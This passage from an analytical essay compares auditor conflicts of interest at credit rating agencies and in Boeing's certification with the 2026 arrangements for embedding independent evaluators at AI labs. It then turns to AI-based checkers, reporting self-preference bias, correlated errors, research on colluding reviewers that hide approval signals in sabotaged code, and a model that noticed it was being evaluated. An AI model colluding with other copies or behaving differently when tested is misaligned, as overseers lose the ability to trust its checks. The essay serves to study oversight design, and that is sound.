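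By the 2000s, a bank that bundled home loans into securities could show its plans to several rating agencies and hire whichever offered the best rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

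Conflicts of interest can't explain all of this. The agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the fees also affected ratings. In one, an agency's monitoring staff judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with issuers, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

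Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch gained market share and competition among credit rating agencies grew, the other two major agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. The independent verification bodies proposed for AI could face similar pressure to be lenient if labs were free to choose among them.

Reforms changed little. In 2008 New York's attorney general made the agencies charge for their initial review, so that an agency would be paid even if the issuer chose a competitor. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to complex securities, but the final law only required a study of the idea. The SEC published the study in 2012 and never created the board, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

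### Boeing's own representatives

In aircraft certification, some of the checkers are even the manufacturer's own employees. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its staff could approve parts of the work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially handed Boeing 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans and had handed over 79 of 91 by late 2016.

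Both MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down on the signal of one faulty sensor. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew this, but it found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

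There is a real case for using company employees, because they know the aircraft and the FAA could hardly hire enough engineers to replace them. Airline travel also became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on them. In December 2020 Congress therefore kept the system but changed it. The FAA now has to approve each new representative, and it can fine a company that interferes with one. It must also review the main safety assumptions behind a critical new design feature before letting the company certify that feature.

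In 2024 an expert panel appointed under that law found that Boeing had made retaliation harder but not impossible, because managers could still influence representatives' pay and their ranking for furloughs. The internal teams that labs have promised under the Joint Commitment will have the same weakness. If someone on such a team rejects an AI-written monitor and delays a release, the people who wanted the release shouldn't decide that person's bonus.

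### Who checks the labs in 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* traces the company's use of outside testers back to GPT-4. This autumn, evaluators began working inside the labs, where they can see some of the research as well as the finished model.

| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can redact certain categories of information |
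| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their training or oversight | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can ask for redactions |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the three. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can make METR remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction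 was justified.

These terms improve on those for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the participating companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. The new terms also followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this, although both had promised evaluators editorial independence in September. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR two days later. Redactions can still remove a lot, as they did from METR's October assessment.

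Reuters also described a proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator who can work for only one lab at a time has more to lose by displeasing it.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had no access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four groups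 seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Two of the restrictions could matter a lot for AI-generated safety work. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results. If that model were doing OpenAI's safety research and failed a test for deception, the public might never find out, although the full report would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

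The other restriction covers what Apollo learns in conversation. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that nobody read the code of an AI-written monitor before approving it. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could at least report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

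Still, OpenAI has chosen credible groups and given them useful work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months studying models during training, testing and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. If AI agents helped build those monitors, this comes close to checking AI-generated safety work. The fourth group, Goodfire, will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He is glad the programme exists but says it falls well short of Altman's promise.

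Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. If the White House agrees, OpenAI has already met the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor. Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December, so its report will come after that deadline.

Evaluators are funded in different ways. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs for the pilot but pays it nothing else, and METR relies mainly on donations. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years.

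Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it depends far less on Anthropic's fees than a small non-profit would. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it formed a group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. Accenture could lose some of that business after an alarming report on Claude.

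A lab that can turn away an evaluator has some influence over it, whoever pays for the evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't depend on fees from labs, but Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that both companies might not let the institute test their new models. For Anthropic, this would be the second such refusal within a month.

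### When the checker is an AI

A lab that uses an AI for the first round of checking chooses the model, writes its instructions and has often trained it. This gives the lab more control over the checker than a client has over a human auditor.

Language models tend to favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng asked models to judge summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people or other models nearly three-quarters of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models also favoured it more.

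A model might prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this with maths, factual and coding questions that had verifiable answers. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But models often favoured their own answers even when those were wrong, which is when a lab most needs a checker. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced the bias.

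Using a different company's model as the checker helps less than one might hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

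All of these experiments used models that are now out of date, and judging a summary is much easier than judging a safety study. Claude caught copies of itself cheating in Anthropic's August experiment, so self-checking can evidently find misconduct that is visible in a transcript. That result is much less reassuring about mistakes the checker would also have made.

A misaligned checker might also approve bad work deliberately. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied this risk when one copy of a model reviews code written by another. The copy writing the code could hide a signal in sabotaged code that tells the reviewer to approve it. The researchers defended against this by mixing in code they knew was sabotaged. A colluding reviewer then has to work out which code came from its partner, and it is exposed if it approves the planted code.

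### Comparing the remedies

Repeat checks are probably the easiest remedy to introduce, because a lab could keep its current auditor. Suppose an auditor approves ten faulty results and a second team re-examines a random 20% of the auditor's approvals. The chance that the second team sees at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the team recognises only half the faults it sees, the chance that it catches at least one is still about 65%. The second team shouldn't know the auditor's verdict, and someone other than the lab should choose the sample.

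Surprise checks are harder to arrange when testing a model than they were in Gujarat. Apollo Research found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models, but it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident in the result. In one case it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Rechecking past research avoids this problem because the agents have already finished the work.

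Choosing auditors by lot would deal with leniency more directly, since a lab could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. The main obstacle is the shortage of candidates. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A lottery could start with eight organisations that have passed security checks. Each lab could exclude only one, because of a stated conflict of interest, since unlimited exclusions would let labs choose their auditors again. The auditor would then be drawn from the other seven.

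Pooled fees help only if the labs don't control the pool. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money, so the plants had no control over it. If six labs ran a pool together, an auditor would no longer depend on any one of them, but all six might prefer lenient auditors. An independent body should hold the money and set the fees in advance. The sums are affordable. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, enough to pay about 200 good AI engineers by Thomas's estimate.

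A checker built on another developer's model addresses shared mistakes, which the other three remedies may not. Suppose Claude reviews 100 faulty studies by other copies of Claude and misses 50. If a rival's model also misses half of all faulty studies and its errors are independent of Claude's, using both leaves 25 undetected. If it instead misses 70% of the studies Claude missed, 35 remain. The second check still helps, but a lab that assumed independence would underestimate how many faulty studies remain.

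A lab that didn't want to show its unpublished research to a competitor's model could run an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model might be a weaker reviewer. If the lab could try five outside models and keep the one that raised the fewest objections, it would be shopping for a grade, much as the banks did. The body that assigns the human auditors should therefore also choose the model and write its instructions.
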